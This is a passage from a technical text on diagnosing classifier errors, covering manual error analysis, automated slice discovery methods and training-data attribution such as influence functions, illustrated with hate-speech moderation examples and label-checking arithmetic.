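In a manual error analysis, someone reads every error, notes a possible reason for each, merges similar notes into categories and counts the errors in each category. Suppose the model makes 28 false positives on the 300 harmless posts in a diagnostic set and 12 false negatives on the 100 hateful ones. The notes might include "quotes a troll", "repeats a slur to complain about it" and "headline about a hate crime". All three could go into one category for posts that quote or report hate.

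The table shows an invented result for the 40 errors. To fill in the fourth column, the analyst also has to look for the same properties in correctly classified posts with the same true label.

| Category | True label | Errors | Correct predictions with the same property | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes or reports hate to condemn it | Harmless | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Praises a woman with a violent verb | Harmless | 6 | 2 | 75% |
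| Negates an attack | Harmless | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Swears in a friendly way | Harmless | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Uses irony | Hateful | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Hints at an insult | Hateful | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Has a doubtful label | Either | 3 | – | – |
| No reason found | Either | 3 | – | – |

The model misclassifies half of the harmless posts that negate an attack but only a tenth of those with friendly swearing, although the third column lists five errors for each. Its false-positive rate on all harmless posts is 9.3%, so friendly swearing seems to make no difference. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on ironic posts runs from about 24% to 91%.

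A reader who knows that a post was misclassified can nearly always think of a reason. One precaution is to mix the errors with correctly classified posts and note the properties of each post before looking at the predictions. Another is to have two people sort the posts separately, since frequent disagreement would mean that the categories are unclear. The last two rows of the table are also worth keeping, because moving their six errors into other categories would exaggerate those categories. Wrong labels are common enough to look for. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) describes several pictures of cars labelled as something else among the mistakes of a classifier that recognises cars. It also points out that finding trends by hand is slow on large and varied datasets.

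*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough manual analysis. Three senior researchers studied the errors of five computer-vision models on more than 12,000 images and agreed on 42 descriptions of situations where the models fail. Annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours matching errors to the descriptions and correcting the outlines of the objects. But a platform with a small diagnostic set has little need to automate the reading, because 40 short posts would take an afternoon at most. Software is more useful when there are hundreds of errors, or when the property they share is hard for a reader to notice.

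### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, automate a similar process for image classifiers. Their method, Bias-to-Text, works on one class at a time:

1. Divide the labelled validation images of the class into those the classifier got wrong and those it got right.
2. Have a captioning model write a description of each misclassified image.
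3. Extract up to 20 common keywords or short phrases from these captions.
4. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.

The last step uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a text that fits it. The score of keyword a is

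score(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

sim(a, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ f_image(x) · f_text(a)

The sum runs over the images x in set D. CLIP's embeddings, f_image and f_text, are scaled to length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If "bamboo" has an average similarity of 0.23 with the misclassified images and 0.20 with the others, the difference is 0.03. The published scores are presumably multiplied by 100, because two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2.

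Kim and colleagues tried the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits the errors and the correct predictions about equally well. On celebrity photographs, "man" scored 1.06 for the class of blond people. The keywords describe the exceptions to what the classifier learned. For example, it had associated blond hair with women, so it made mistakes on blond men.

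This comparison stays within one true class, unlike D-Ref's. It also averages over all images, so a keyword that fits many errors keeps a high score even if it also fits one correct prediction.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and a measure of the classifier's accuracy on images that fit the keyword. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers measure how much more similar the keyword is to the errors than to the correct predictions. A better check would be to collect new pictures of waterbirds among bamboo and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

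The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, slightly more than the diagnostic sets of Bose and colleagues. The celebrity set has 19,867 images. Captioning them took about 30 minutes, and further processing took under a minute. Captions from all five captioning models produced the keywords "man", "forest" and "beach", but captions from only one produced "rainforest" and "lake". Captions may be uninformative for medical or satellite images. Some keywords revealed errors in the labels rather than in the classifier. For example, "bee" appeared as a keyword for the class "fly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because some pictures labelled "fly" showed bees.

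For hate speech, a language model could write a short description of each misclassified post in place of a caption. Many posts could then share the description "quotes an insult to criticise it", even if they quote different insults.

### Clustering embeddings

*Domino* (2022) starts from the embeddings of the examples and describes the groups only afterwards. It uses a *mixture model*, a statistical method that assumes the examples come from several groups, each with a typical embedding and a certain spread around it. An ordinary mixture model would group images by what they show, whether or not the classifier got them right. Domino also uses the true label and the classifier's prediction. In simplified form, an example fits a group well if the following sum is high:

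log P(group) + log P(embedding | group) + w × log P(label | group) + w × log P(prediction | group)

The weight w controls how strongly the groups separate errors from correct predictions. Kim and colleagues ran Domino for comparison with w set to 10, as its paper suggests. Suppose two groups consist of harmless posts, and the classifier labels 90% of group A as hate but 10% of group B. For a false positive, this difference favours group A by a factor of (0.9/0.1)¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The post can still fit group B better if its embedding is more than 3.5 billion times as probable there. This is possible because an embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and small differences in each of them multiply. The groups therefore still depend on content as well as on errors.

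Domino then describes each group by finding a text whose CLIP embedding is close to it. *Domino* reports tests on natural images, medical images and time series in which the right answers were known. The method identified 36% of the error slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of the settings. Its descriptions can be nonsensical. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) relays a finding that Domino suggested "mammoth" on a bird-classification task.

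Kim and colleagues report that Bias-to-Text identified blond men and waterbirds on land much more accurately than Domino did, but the comparison favoured their method. They used its keywords, such as "man", to write prompts for CLIP, which is good at recognising men. For the birds, they had CLIP classify the backgrounds as land or water, the same division that defined the right answer.

Posts can also be clustered by their embeddings. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (2023) presents Edisa, a method that finds coherent groups of texts on which a classifier underperforms, and a benchmark that unites the members under concepts people can understand. Clustering may work less well for hate speech, because two posts on the same topic may have similar embeddings even if one makes an attack and the other negates it. The clusters may then reflect topics such as immigration or sport, with the posts that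 negate attacks scattered among them.

### Starting from concepts

Bias-to-Text and Domino both use a second model to describe the classifier's errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that these explanations are disconnected from how the classifier made its decisions. For example, a caption may mention bamboo when the classifier reacted to the colour green.

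CB-SLICE avoids this by analysing *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people can understand and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Such a model for moderation might estimate the probability that a post mentions women, contains an insult or quotes someone. An analyst can change one of these estimates and see how the predicted label changes.

The method first looks for concepts that could explain the errors. For each misclassified example and each concept, it calculates

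T = (1 − c) × D(y₀ ‖ y) + c × D(y₁ ‖ y)

Here c is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, y is its original prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are its predictions with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method averages T over the errors of each true class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.

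It then clusters the errors by the model's estimates for those concepts, using a mixture model that also favours groups with the same true and predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move its members to a different group. Since there may be too many groups to inspect, Konforti and colleagues rank them. The ranking favours groups whose members received the same wrong label and have similar concept estimates, and it penalises very small groups.

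Suppose a model gives a harmless post that quotes an insult a 90% chance of being hateful. Setting "quotes someone" to absent changes nothing, but setting it to present lowers the chance to 10%, so D(y₁ ‖ y) is about 1.76. If the model originally gave a 20% probability that the post contained a quotation, T is 0.35. If it gave 1%, T is only about 0.02, even though its error about the quotation was larger. The formula therefore gives little weight to a concept that the model predicted confidently but wrongly.

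A related problem affects unstable features. A model may correctly recognise that a post mentions women and then label it as hate because most posts about women in the source data were hateful. This error arises in the step from concepts to label, although Konforti and colleagues argue that systematic errors in these models must originate in the concept predictions. Since the model is confident that the post mentions women, T will usually be low for that concept, and the method may discard the concept that led to the error.

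Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. It needs more annotation than those methods because the misclassified examples need concept labels as well as class labels. Labelling 200 errors for 20 concepts takes 4,000 extra judgements. The model itself must also have been trained on data with concept labels. Most hate-speech classifiers have no concept layer, so a platform would have to train a new model to use the method, and the diagnosis would apply to that new model.

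### Starting from hypotheses

GH-ESD begins with descriptions of possible failures and then checks each one against the errors. It was designed for models that locate objects in images, where failures often depend on how objects are arranged. A language model suggests general difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", and further hypotheses come from captions of the images under study. A second model, which can read both text and images, then judges how well each hypothesis fits each object. Its score is

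c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's internal scores for answering yes and no. If they are 2 and 0, c is 0.88.

If a hypothesis is correct, the model should make more errors on objects that fit it better. GH-ESD therefore takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line between score and error within a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. This rule seems easy to satisfy by chance with little data. If a window contains five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model errs only on the last two, the slope is 30. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend discarding windows with too few objects, but give fewer than five only as an example. They also tried a rank-correlation test that requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance,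 which would be a safer choice for a small diagnostic set.

They tested the method on the manually analysed images described above. On object detection, its precision at 10 (normally the share of a group's ten highest-ranked examples that really belong to it) was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. The test was easier than real use because Zhang, Wang and colleagues had replaced every wrong prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so there were no unexplained errors to make the grouping harder.

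The approach would transfer easily to posts. UNMASK works in a similar way on text, but its short programs can't detect features such as whether a post repeats an insult to condemn it. That requires a model that can interpret the whole post. Such a model may misread quotation and irony in the same ways as the classifier, so a person should check a sample of its answers.

### Finding more members of a known group

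An analyst who has noticed five false positives that quote an insult may want to find the others without reading everything. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, study how few human judgements this takes. A second classifier learns to recognise the group from a few examples, then repeatedly picks another example for a person to judge and learns from the answer. The person judges only whether the example belongs to the group, because the data already have toxicity labels.

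The experiments used Jigsaw's online comments and the internal representations of Llama 3.1, an open language model. For identity groups, such as comments about women or Christians, a few hundred judgements were enough for high accuracy. Results for the groups "disagree" and "sad" did not improve significantly with fewer than 1,000 judgements. Zhang, Wald and colleagues describe these groups as reaction-based, so the names probably refer to how readers responded to a comment. Such comments have fewer words in common than comments about women do.

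Picking the examples that the second classifier was least sure about worked better than picking varied or random ones. This uncertainty is about whether an example belongs to the group, so this form of uncertainty sampling can still find the source model's confident mistakes.

The table gives the best results for "disagree". A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

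| Representation | Classifier for the group | Accuracy | Judgements used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's internal numbers | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Llama's internal numbers | Linear classifier | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear classifier | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The 85.8% calls for some caution because it is the highest test accuracy the method reached. Zhang, Wald and colleagues don't report how common the group was, which makes the accuracy hard to judge. They also say that the neural network needed careful tuning, and someone with only 250 judgements would have few left over for that.

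The 250 judgements are also in addition to the toxicity labels for 12,504 comments, far more than most diagnostic sets have. A platform with 300 labelled posts could read them all. The method may be more useful in a second round of labelling, when the platform needs more posts with a suspected property and a keyword search can't find them. The platform would then have to label those posts for hate as well.

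The groups in these experiments came from existing annotations, so the results show how well a classifier can recognise a predefined group. They don't establish that the toxicity classifier made more errors on that group.

### Describing errors in words

Clarify relies on people to find the pattern. Its interface shows the validation images of one class, with correct predictions on the left and errors on the right, and the user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then finds the images that fit the description, and the interface scores how well it separates errors from correct predictions, from 0 to 1. The user can then revise the description. For example, "red" may work poorly for misclassified red squares if CLIP doesn't recognise the colour reliably, while "red square" works better.

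Lee and colleagues tested the interface with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. For the blond celebrities, Lee and colleagues list 19 best-scoring phrases from individual participants. Nine are "men" or "males", the known problem. Several others describe darker shades of blond, a group the researchers had not known about. The classifier may have failed on that group because the line between blond and brown hair is unclear, in which case the labels may be partly to blame. Some participants gave answers that were too general to use or merely described the class, and some noticed only large, obvious objects.

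The researchers also used the interface themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups on which a classifier made unusually many errors, with an average accuracy of 21.1%. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but failed on every sliding door on a car. The ImageNet validation set has only about 50 images per class, so some of these groups must be very small, but the classifier also did worse on them in ImageNet-V2, a separate collection.

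Lee and colleagues also ran Bias-to-Text on several of the same classes. Its top keywords often described the class itself, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The classifier's accuracy on the groups defined by the keywords was 45.2%, so the keywords identified less severe failures than the human descriptions did. But the comparison favoured their own method, Clarify, because they chose classes in which they had already used it to find a problem. They suggest using automatic keywords to give people ideas.

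In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask annotators for more detailed descriptions of text errors and turn these into rules. Their method, REMOTE, needs the source model but not its training data. Annotators receive a small random sample of unlabelled target texts, each with a heat map of its words' attribution scores. They label each text and write an explanation if the scores don't match their own judgement.

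An explanation can refer to a particular word, a type of word (such as a verb, a person's name or a negative word), or a relation between words. In one example, a classifier missed a hateful sentence that called Sweden a failure. An annotator could explain that "to be a failure" modifies "Sweden", and that "Sweden" should be neutral while "failure" should count more towards hate. A parser converts such explanations into logical rules using a dictionary that links 301 common expressions to 83 operations.

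The rules can then find similar texts among the unlabelled target data. For example, a sentiment classifier had labelled "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive. The annotator's explanation described a negative word followed by "than" and a positive word, and advised giving "distressing" more importance. A strict search would require those same words. A softer search also matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", because "depressing" and "entertaining" are similar in meaning to "distressing" and "attractive".

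The softer search also tolerates different distances between words. If a rule allows a distance of up to r words and the actual distance d is larger, the match gets a score of

z = max(1 − ¼ × ((d − r) / (r + 1))², 0)

With r = 2, two words five apart score 0.75, and two words eight apart score 0. When a rule has two conditions with scores z₁ and z₂, the combined score is max(z₁ + z₂ − 1, 0), so a word match of 0.9 and a distance score of 0.75 give 0.65.

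These rules can describe the negation and word combinations that a token list misses. Irony is harder to describe, because the words and their relations may be the same as in a sincere post. The explanations also inherit the weaknesses of attribution scores. Annotators write an explanation when a heat map looks wrong to them, even if the prediction is right. This can reveal a dependence that has not caused an error in the sample, but it provides no evidence that the dependence does harm in the target domain.

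### Do discovered groups lead people to correct hypotheses?

Most tests of slice discovery check whether a method recovers groups that the researchers already know about. In practice, somebody has to look at a group and work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 participants, using photographs of everyday scenes and a model that detects objects such as stop signs. Participants looked at groups of images in which the model had often missed an object, and described where they thought it did badly. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, another clustering method, and others were random samples of errors.

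The study produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers checked each one on images that fitted its description. They used CLIP to rank the images of the relevant class by similarity to the description, then picked out up to 40 that really matched. The measure of success was the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on images that fit the description

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold, such as 20 percentage points. For example, if a model finds 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points. A large gap doesn't show that snow causes the errors, since the snowy photographs may also be darker or taken from further away.

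Participants were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced than from randomly chosen errors, although the methods did not always help. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many of the 20 displayed images fitted a participant's description and whether the hypothesis was correct. Earlier evaluations had often treated a group as useful if most of its members fitted one description.

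Base rates may explain part of this result. Suppose the description "shows a street" fits 15 of 20 misclassified photographs of bicycles. If it also fits three quarters of all bicycle photographs, it does not help explain why the model failed on these 20.

Different participants also often gave different descriptions of the same group. In the worked example above, one reader might describe the first category as "quotations", another as "posts about racism" and a third as "news reports". Each description would lead a platform to collect different posts. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on a wrong hypothesis can waste effort or even make the model worse on other groups. A platform with a diagnostic set would therefore do well to ask several people to describe each group independently, then label new posts that fit each description, including some that fit only one. If the model misclassifies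 quotations about football as often as quotations about racism, "posts about racism" is probably the wrong description.

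## Tracing target errors back to the training data

A word list or an error slice shows what the misclassified target posts have in common, but not which source posts caused the errors. If the misclassified posts share a word, an analyst can search the source corpus for it. If they don't, or if some of the source labels are wrong, the analyst needs another way to find those source posts.

The most direct way to trace an error to a training post is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means removing the post, retraining the model, and checking whether its loss on a misclassified target post falls. The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. Here it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. Bose and colleagues trained on 8,720 Waseem posts for six epochs of about 2 minutes each, so retraining once per post would take about 73 days. *Training-data attribution*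 methods estimate the change in loss without retraining.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s to modern classifiers. An *influence function* estimates how the loss on one target example would change if one training example had slightly more weight in training:

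influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and t is the target example. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ∇L(t) does the same for t. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Where it curves sharply, changing the parameters quickly raises the loss on the other training examples, so multiplying by the inverse of H makes the influence smaller.

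If the influence is positive, giving z more weight in training would increase the loss on t. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes the loss on t by roughly −influence/n.

Suppose ten source posts contain "women", eight of them hateful and two harmless. A model with a single parameter learns to give every such post an 80% chance of being hateful. The harmless target post "Women deserve equal pay everywhere" then has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. In this model the gradient is 0.8 for a harmless post with the word and −0.2 for a hateful one, and H is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The influence on the target post is therefore

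- hateful source post: −0.8 × (−0.2) / 0.16 = +1
- harmless source post: −0.8 × 0.8 / 0.16 = −4

| Posts removed | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One hateful | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| One harmless | +0.40 | +0.59 |
| Both harmless | +0.80 | Unlimited |

In the last row, only hateful posts remain, so the model moves towards certainty and the loss keeps growing. The estimate is accurate only for small changes to the training data, and Koh and Liang leave open how to handle larger ones, such as removing a whole subpopulation.

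All eight hateful posts have correct labels and the same influence. With 800 hateful and 200 harmless posts, removing one hateful post would reduce the loss by only about 0.001. When hundreds of ordinary posts together create a false association, ranking them by influence adds little to a keyword search. Influence scores are more informative when a few training examples cause many errors.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

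Koh and Liang altered a training set to cause errors on test data, using the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. A logistic regression model used 127 features to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test data.

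Koh and Liang first looked at the model's coefficients, but 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. They then picked one misclassified child at random and calculated the influence of every training record on that prediction. The records of the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record. The three for children who had returned to hospital pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed it the other way. Their influence was so large partly because almost no other records constrained the child feature's coefficient.

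All four records were accurate. The errors came from the 20 missing records, and influence scores can't identify records that are absent. An analyst would have to notice that the model had learned about children from four cases and ask whether those were typical. The test also favoured the method because it used logistic regression, which suits the influence formula well. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) describes a variant in which the researchers used another type of model and removed some patients in their forties who had one of the two outcomes. It reports that influence scores could again be used to detect the mismatch.

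### A probing set for mislabelled comments

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used a similar approach to find wrong labels. They studied comments that insult a group without obviously toxic words. Perspective API, a moderation tool from Jigsaw and Google, gave these comments low toxicity scores. Its training data are secret, so Han and Tsvetkov trained a BERT model to imitate it on 12,000 comments. Of these, 8,000 were harmless, 2,000 were openly offensive and 2,000 were disguised insults labelled non-toxic. On test data, the imitation recognised 97.2% of the open insults but only 1.2% of the disguised ones.

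A separate *probing set* of 100 disguised insults served as the target errors. Han and Tsvetkov looked for the training comments that had done most to push the model towards the wrong label on these. Besides influence functions, they tried a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian:

gradient product(z, t) = Σ ∇L(z) · ∇L(t)

The sum runs over copies of the model saved after each training epoch, and the gradient for t uses the wrong label. A high score means that training on z moved the model towards the error on t. The table shows how many of the 2,000 mislabelled comments appeared near the top of each ranking.

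| Ranking method | In the top 500 | In the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among comments labelled non-toxic | 100 | 400 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 162 | 570 |
| Loss on the training comment | 267 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 806 |
| Gradient product | 290 | 961 |

Probing with the gradient product found 186 more than the third method, which uses training loss alone and no probing set. The gradient product did just as well with a smaller probing set of 20 comments, finding 962 on average.

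Correcting the wrong labels among the top 2,000 and retraining raised recall on disguised insults from 1.2% to 37.5%. Flipping all 2,000 labels without checking them raised it to 51.1%, but the share of harmless comments that the model classified correctly fell from 99.6% to 87.6%.

A fifth of the comments labelled non-toxic were mislabelled by design, and the probing comments came from the same corpus. Both conditions made the search easier than it would be for most platforms. The search also didn't always find comments about the same group as the probe. For one sexist probe, the gradient product ranked a homophobic comment highest.

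### Training examples that harm a group

A single error may be untypical, so Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, work with groups of validation examples. The error slices found in a diagnostic set could serve as these groups. D3M approximates the model's output on each validation example as a sum of coefficients, one per training example. A negative coefficient means that the training example makes the correct answer less likely. The method averages the coefficients within each group and combines the groups into one score for training example i:

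A(i) = Σ w(g) × c(g, i), with w(g) = exp(loss of g) / Σ exp(loss of every group)

Suppose the average loss is 1.2 on harmless posts that quote an insult and 0.3 on other harmless posts. The weights are then 0.71 and 0.29. A training post with coefficients of −0.03 for the first group and +0.02 for the second scores about −0.016. D3M removes all training examples with negative scores and retrains the model.

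One test used celebrity photographs in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. D3M raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6% by removing about 10,000 of 50,000 photographs. Balancing the groups by random deletion would have removed 30,000. On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which negation words often accompany one label, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 67.2% to 76.0%. Many of the celebrity photographs in the lowest-scoring subgroups had wrong labels, such as grey hair for platinum blond. Annotation mistakes probably caused part of the harm, so a platform should check the labels before deleting anything.

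*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that reweights training examples instead of removing them. The method needs separate labelled sets for adjusting the weights and for validation.

### Estimation errors in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This is usually false for deep networks, and their Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy, *damping*, adds a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between damped estimates and the results of retraining for a network with 2,616 parameters. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

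*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such estimates identify the right examples. They further trained the chat model Llama2-7b on 20 harmful and 230 benign examples, after which it answered harmful requests. Three estimation methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, whereas a random choice would pick one in 8%. On a second model, Mistral-7b, the methods ranked a harmful example first in 10% to 21% of cases.

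Choosing the training example with the most similar internal representation succeeded in at least 96% of cases on both models. This may be because instructions for crimes are easy to distinguish from ordinary requests. Han and Tsvetkov compared four methods on disguised insults, which look more like harmless comments, and embedding similarity was the weakest.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained pairs of language models, one on a full text collection and one on the same collection without sentences of a certain kind. If only the first model learned a grammatical construction, the removed sentences must have taught it. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential were of the removed kind. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only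 30% for "The boy hurt himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

Practitioners therefore often calculate influence for only part of a network. Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of an image classifier, which reduced the problem to logistic regression. Comparing several methods also helps, since *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete view. The most reliable check is to remove the suspected examples and retrain, but this can take a lot of computation. It took about 5,700 GPU hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar.

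### Different results from different training runs

Training involves chance, for example in the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained classifiers on the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits and changed only the starting parameters. Influence scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.78 for the gradient product over saved copies of the model. Even the results of actual leave-one-out retraining had a correlation of only 0.04, so approximating it more accurately won't make the scores consistent between runs.

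*dattri* (2024) reports that the quality scores of most attribution methods varied little over five training runs. This is consistent with unstable rankings of individual examples, because the scores rate a method's average performance, which can stay the same while the rankings change.

The usual remedy is to average scores over many models. D3M, for instance, uses 100, each trained on half the data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that averaged scores were more stable and often better for finding examples that an attacker had planted. But the methods with the most consistent scores did worst at that task.

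*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence relative to the random variation between training runs. The score is the difference between the results with and without the example, divided by the standard deviation between runs. If removing a post changes the loss by 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the score is 0.5. A statistical test on one run, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect that removal only about 13% of the time. The paper's algorithm estimates the score from a single training run, and it detected planted examples in training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

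The choice of target examples also affects the attribution results. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the difference in influence scores between two labels varied from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers sampled. A platform with a few dozen errors can split them in half and check whether both halves trace back to the same training posts.

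### Missing training data

Attribution is impossible without the training examples. Han and Tsvetkov partly got around this by imitating Perspective, a closed model. Researchers can use this method to find mislabelled comments in the data used for the imitation, but not in the data that Perspective's developers used. Even a public corpus may be incomplete, as with the racist tweets that have disappeared from the Waseem corpus. When the data are available but very large, researchers score only a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled five million sentences and acknowledge that they may have missed influential ones.

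### Unusual examples at the top of the list

Training examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they tend to have high influence on many unrelated predictions. This is why each harmless post among the ten had four times the influence of a hateful one. A mislabelled or very odd post can therefore appear near the top of the list for errors it has little to do with.

Sindlinger and colleagues prevented this by scaling all gradients to the same length, but that gave more weight to very short texts. When they traced facts learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top examples were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

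They also took a training sentence's influence on the correct version of the test sentence and subtracted its influence on an incorrect version. A hate speech analyst could do something similar with "Women deserve equal pay everywhere" and "Teachers deserve equal pay everywhere". A strange source post that affects both predictions equally would score zero, while attacks on women should stay near the top of the ranking.

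## Testing whether a suspected cause is real

Suppose a diagnostic set contains 12 posts labelled harmless that include the word "females", and the source model classifies eight of them as hate. The word may have caused these errors, but the count doesn't prove it. Annotators may have mislabelled some of the eight posts, the count may be due to chance, or something else in the posts may have caused the errors. Wrong labels distort every later test, so it makes sense to check the labels first.

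### Checking the labels

A model can apply its source corpus's definition of hate perfectly and still disagree with the target labels. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions behind six English datasets, including Waseem and HatEval. Waseem and Hovy's rules count support for hashtags such as #BanIslam as hate, and allow an offensive screen name to decide an ambiguous case. HatEval's definition mentions neither. A third dataset, Davidson, separates hate from offensive language, and only 17% of its tweets are neither. Merging the two classes therefore makes 83% of the examples positive, while counting only the hate class as positive treats many insults as harmless.

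Fortuna and colleagues also compared the average word embeddings of each category. The tweets labelled sexist in Waseem's dataset were closer to a general category of toxic Wikipedia comments than to the misogynous tweets in another dataset. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most public datasets are incompatible because researchers define equivalent concepts differently. The written definitions are clearer evidence of this than the embeddings, which can't isolate the effect of the labelling rule because the datasets also differ in topic and platform.

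*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) proposes explicit criteria for defining hate speech and writing annotation guidelines, but acknowledges that clear definitions solve only some of the difficulties. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) notes that vague or varying definitions can make annotation inconsistent.

Annotators can label the posts behind one suspected cause under both the source and target labelling rules in minutes, although doing this for a whole dataset is slow. If the model's answer is right under the source corpus's written rule, the error is only weak evidence that the word is unstable.

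Annotators also make mistakes under a single rule. Fortuna and colleagues found contradictions in a set of 159,571 Wikipedia comments. The annotation instructions define obscenity, insults, identity hate and threats as kinds of toxicity, yet 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats lack the toxic label. These are at most 0.4% of the comments, but the check misses wrong labels that don't contradict each other. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) labelled each sentence of a Kindle book review with the rating of the whole review. They read 500 of the sentences and found 16 wrong labels (3.2%).

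Correcting labels only where the model appears to be wrong creates a new bias. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 posts and annotators have mislabelled a random 5% of all posts.

| | Counted as an error | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model is really wrong | 190 | 10 |
| Model is really right | 40 | 760 |

The apparent error rate is 23%, and the true rate is 20%. Rereading the 230 apparent errors removes the 40 cases where the label was wrong and the prediction was right, which leaves 190 errors, or 19%. The other ten real errors are missed because their wrong labels match the wrong predictions, so they were never counted as errors. Rereading only the apparent errors can therefore lower the count but can't raise it.

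The partly corrected labels also favour the model whose errors prompted the corrections. A second model that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently will be right on about eight of the ten posts that still have wrong labels, and those correct answers will be counted as errors. It will appear to make about 206 errors, compared with the first model's 190. This matters if a platform later uses the same posts to compare the original model with a corrected version.

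The remedy is to reread a random sample of the apparently correct predictions as well, without showing annotators what the model predicted. If they reread one in ten of the 770, they can expect to find about one hidden error, which represents ten in the full set and brings the total back to 200. An estimate based on one post is very rough, so a larger sample is better. Label errors may also not be random. If annotators, like the model, tend to see hate in posts about "females", the hidden errors will be concentrated in the posts under suspicion.

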